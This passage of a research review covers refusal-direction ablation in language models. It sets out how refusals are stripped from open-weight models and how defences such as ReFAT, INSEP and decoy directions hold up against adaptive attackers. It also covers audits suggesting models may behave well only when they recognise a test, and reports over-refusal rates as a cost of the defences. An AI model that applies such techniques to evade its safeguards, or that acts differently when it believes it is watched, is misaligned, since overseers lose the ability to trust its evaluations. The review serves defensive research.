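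DeepRefusal had other drawbacks that did not show up in its MMLU scores. Llama 3's MT-Bench score for conversation quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, though ordinary refusal training on the same data also lowered it, to 6.27. Over-refusal was 28.5%, compared with 20.0% for the same training without ablation, and it reached 49.5% when the ablation covered every position.

The results for extended refusal are better supported than the explanation for them. As Abu Shairah and colleagues expected, ablation reduced the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts by less than it did in ordinary models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the distance fell by 13%, compared with 38% in the original model. This shows that information about harm survived, but not that the model used it to refuse. A simpler possibility is that the model now opens with a neutral overview and refuses only some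 sentences later, so a direction computed from the prompt misses much of the decision. The score may also overstate how well the method works, because the judge only decided whether a response was safe, and a model that gave the overview and then trailed off would have counted as refusing.

But extra refusal training alone probably doesn't explain the gain. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ordinary refusals, it still answered 73.3% of harmful requests after ablation.

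### Later tests of these defences

ReFAT is the only one of the three with a substantial outside test, and it did poorly. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained six published defences on eight models and attacked each with four kinds of weight edit and one kind of prompt. They combined the results in one score:

score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

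Averaged over the eight models, the harm score was 0.391 with ReFAT and 0.469 with no defence, but ReFAT was worse than no defence on five of them. On Qwen2.5 7B, ReFAT lowered the harm score under ordinary refusal ablation only from 0.80 to 0.73, and raised the score under three of the other attacks.

There are some reasons to discount this result. Brugere and colleagues were comparing ReFAT with their own defence. They used ReFAT's published settings on every model, but found that tuning could raise the scores of most defences by up to 0.32. ReFAT also beat the undefended model on Mistral 7B, which belongs to a model family used in the original trial. However, when Xie and colleagues tried a similar idea, recomputing the direction during training as ReFAT does, Llama 3 still answered 75.8% of harmful requests after ablation. ReFAT can work, but developers can't assume that it will work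 on a new model.

The combined score matters because broken models rarely give useful harmful answers. A defence called AMRA reduced average harm on Qwen2.5 7B from 0.50 to 0.06, but barely half of its responses were coherent or answered the question. Its score was

0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848 = 0.42

while the undefended model scored 0.47. Judged by harm alone, AMRA would have looked like the best defence on that model.

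INSEP itself tries to hide the difference that ablation relies on. For the average readings m₁ and m₂ of harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction, and the variances s₁² and s₂² of those readings, training reduces

(m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

while rewarding the model for refusing and answering as before. Refusal then has to depend on something that this direction doesn't capture. INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models, but Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. They did not test extended refusal or DeepRefusal either.

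Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, edited a few neurons so that harmful prompts produce a large decoy signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who estimates the refusal direction from a difference in means then finds mostly the decoy. In Llama 3 8B, this defence cut compliance after ordinary ablation from 85% to 1.8%. Against an attacker who kept re-estimating the direction and removing what was found, compliance was 65%, compared with 58% for the best of the trained defences in their comparison. Results against one fixed ablation are therefore very weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts.

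### Who can ablate, and what follows for releases

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can ablate it, and so can the company that runs a hosted one. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't, because they can only send and receive text.

Users of hosted models can sometimes achieve an effect similar to ablation by other means. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of adversarial prompt shifted activations away from the refusal direction in three models. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the prompts largely stopped working. This is much stronger evidence than the original refusal experiments provided with a single suffix, and it gives operators of hosted models a reason to care about these defences too. In Llama 3 8B, ReFAT cut the success rate of one such attack from 27.1% to 13.3%. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model can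 also change its behaviour without seeing the weights.

The operator of a hosted model can add filters, watch for misuse and close accounts. The publisher of an open-weight model can add safeguards only before release, and anyone can then study the model for as long as they like. Muhamed and colleagues note that thousands of models with their refusals removed are already available to download. The trials of INSEP, DeepRefusal and the decoy method all leave out attackers who retrain the model, which is a large gap for open-weight models.

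These defences can still make tampering harder or the tampered model less useful. Ablation lowered the MMLU score of the extended-refusal Llama 2 from 46.4 to 41.8, and that of the ordinary model from 47.5 to 46.8. The larger drop is a modest deterrent. A publisher deciding whether a model is safe to release should assume that someone will remove its refusals, and ask what it could then help people do.

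Developers who edit a model before release usually want the edit to last. A false-refusal ablation built into the weights reaches every user and adds no computation when the model runs, but any rise in harmful compliance that a small test missed also reaches every user. Customers may then fine-tune the model, with unpredictable effects on the edit.

Fine-tuning can also erode the safety training around the edit. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 7B on an ordinary task and measured its safety under four kinds of harmful prompting, where lower scores are safer. The average score was 53.84 after normal fine-tuning and 18.43 when they froze the half of the weights most relevant to safety. When they first changed the coordinates of the weights to concentrate safety in fewer of them, the score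 was 14.67 with 10% frozen. Like LoX's strengthening of safety-trained weights, this method may help customers who want to keep a model safe, but other customers can unfreeze the weights.

### Audits that suppress a representation

Auditors can suppress a representation to learn what it does. So far they have mainly done this with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and misbehave afterwards.

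Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports safety assessments of the model, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the work on evaluation awareness. Anthropic's researchers found features related to evaluations that became more active during training. They steered the model against these features, and against directions derived from contrasting statements that a scenario was real or fictional. This made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and sometimes also made it give more misaligned responses.

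The worrying interpretation is that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests. But Hua notes that one of the features concerned AI safety, and suppressing that feature could make a model less careful in any setting. Steering might also stop a model from saying that it may be in a test without stopping it from recognising one. Applying the same steering to conversations that look nothing like tests would be a useful control. If misaligned responses rose just as much there, evaluation awareness would be a poor explanation for the increase.

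Another way to check the method is to use a model whose hidden behaviour is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints (optional labels in code) more often during evaluation. Steering made it write code during evaluation as it would in deployment. The steering vector came from the model before this training, so it was not simply extracted from the behaviour the training had added. This is good evidence that the technique can work, though type hints are a far simpler behaviour than deception.

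Anthropic has continued this kind of audit. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, reports that the company looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos's activations and studied what happened when researchers suppressed it.

An audit that suppresses one direction and sees no change can also miss a real problem, because the model may still recognise tests through another direction, or later layers may have compensated. Auditors should therefore treat a change in behaviour as a lead to investigate and take only weak reassurance from seeing none.

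### What to test before claiming removal

Ablation studies usually use a random direction as the control, but this is a weak control. Riché and colleagues suppress an unwanted trait by attaching a small, frozen set of added weights that already produces the trait, training the model with these weights attached, and then removing them. Random weights of the same overall size had about the same effect as attaching nothing, but weights trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted one in several setups. With only the random control, researchers would have attributed the intervention's whole effect to its content. Ablation studies therefore also need a comparison with a direction for an unrelated trait.

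Tests should cover several forms of the behaviour and several ways of asking for it. Some adversarial prompts still defeated ReFAT in Llama 3 by getting the model to use Italian or slang, probably because the harmless prompts used to compute its refusal direction were too uniform. Tests of refusal should at least cover different kinds of harm, reasons for refusing other than harm, and more than one language. Testers should also recompute the direction on the edited model and ablate again, as the decoy and Llama 2 results show. Searching for ways around the edit is a harder test, but the search may create a route that the model would never otherwise use, as with the clamped features.

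Multiple-choice scores aren't enough to show that a model kept its other abilities. DeepRefusal left Llama 3's MMLU score almost unchanged, but the model's conversation worsened, and AMRA's incoherence was obvious only from reading its responses. Trials should report harmful compliance and over-refusal in the same table, and use enough prompts to detect a rise of a few points.

Finally, the tests should be repeated after fine-tuning, which brought refusal back in the experiments by Glass and colleagues. Some runs should use data with no examples of the suppressed behaviour, and others should include a few, because customers' data will often contain some. An unedited copy of the model should get the same fine-tuning for comparison.
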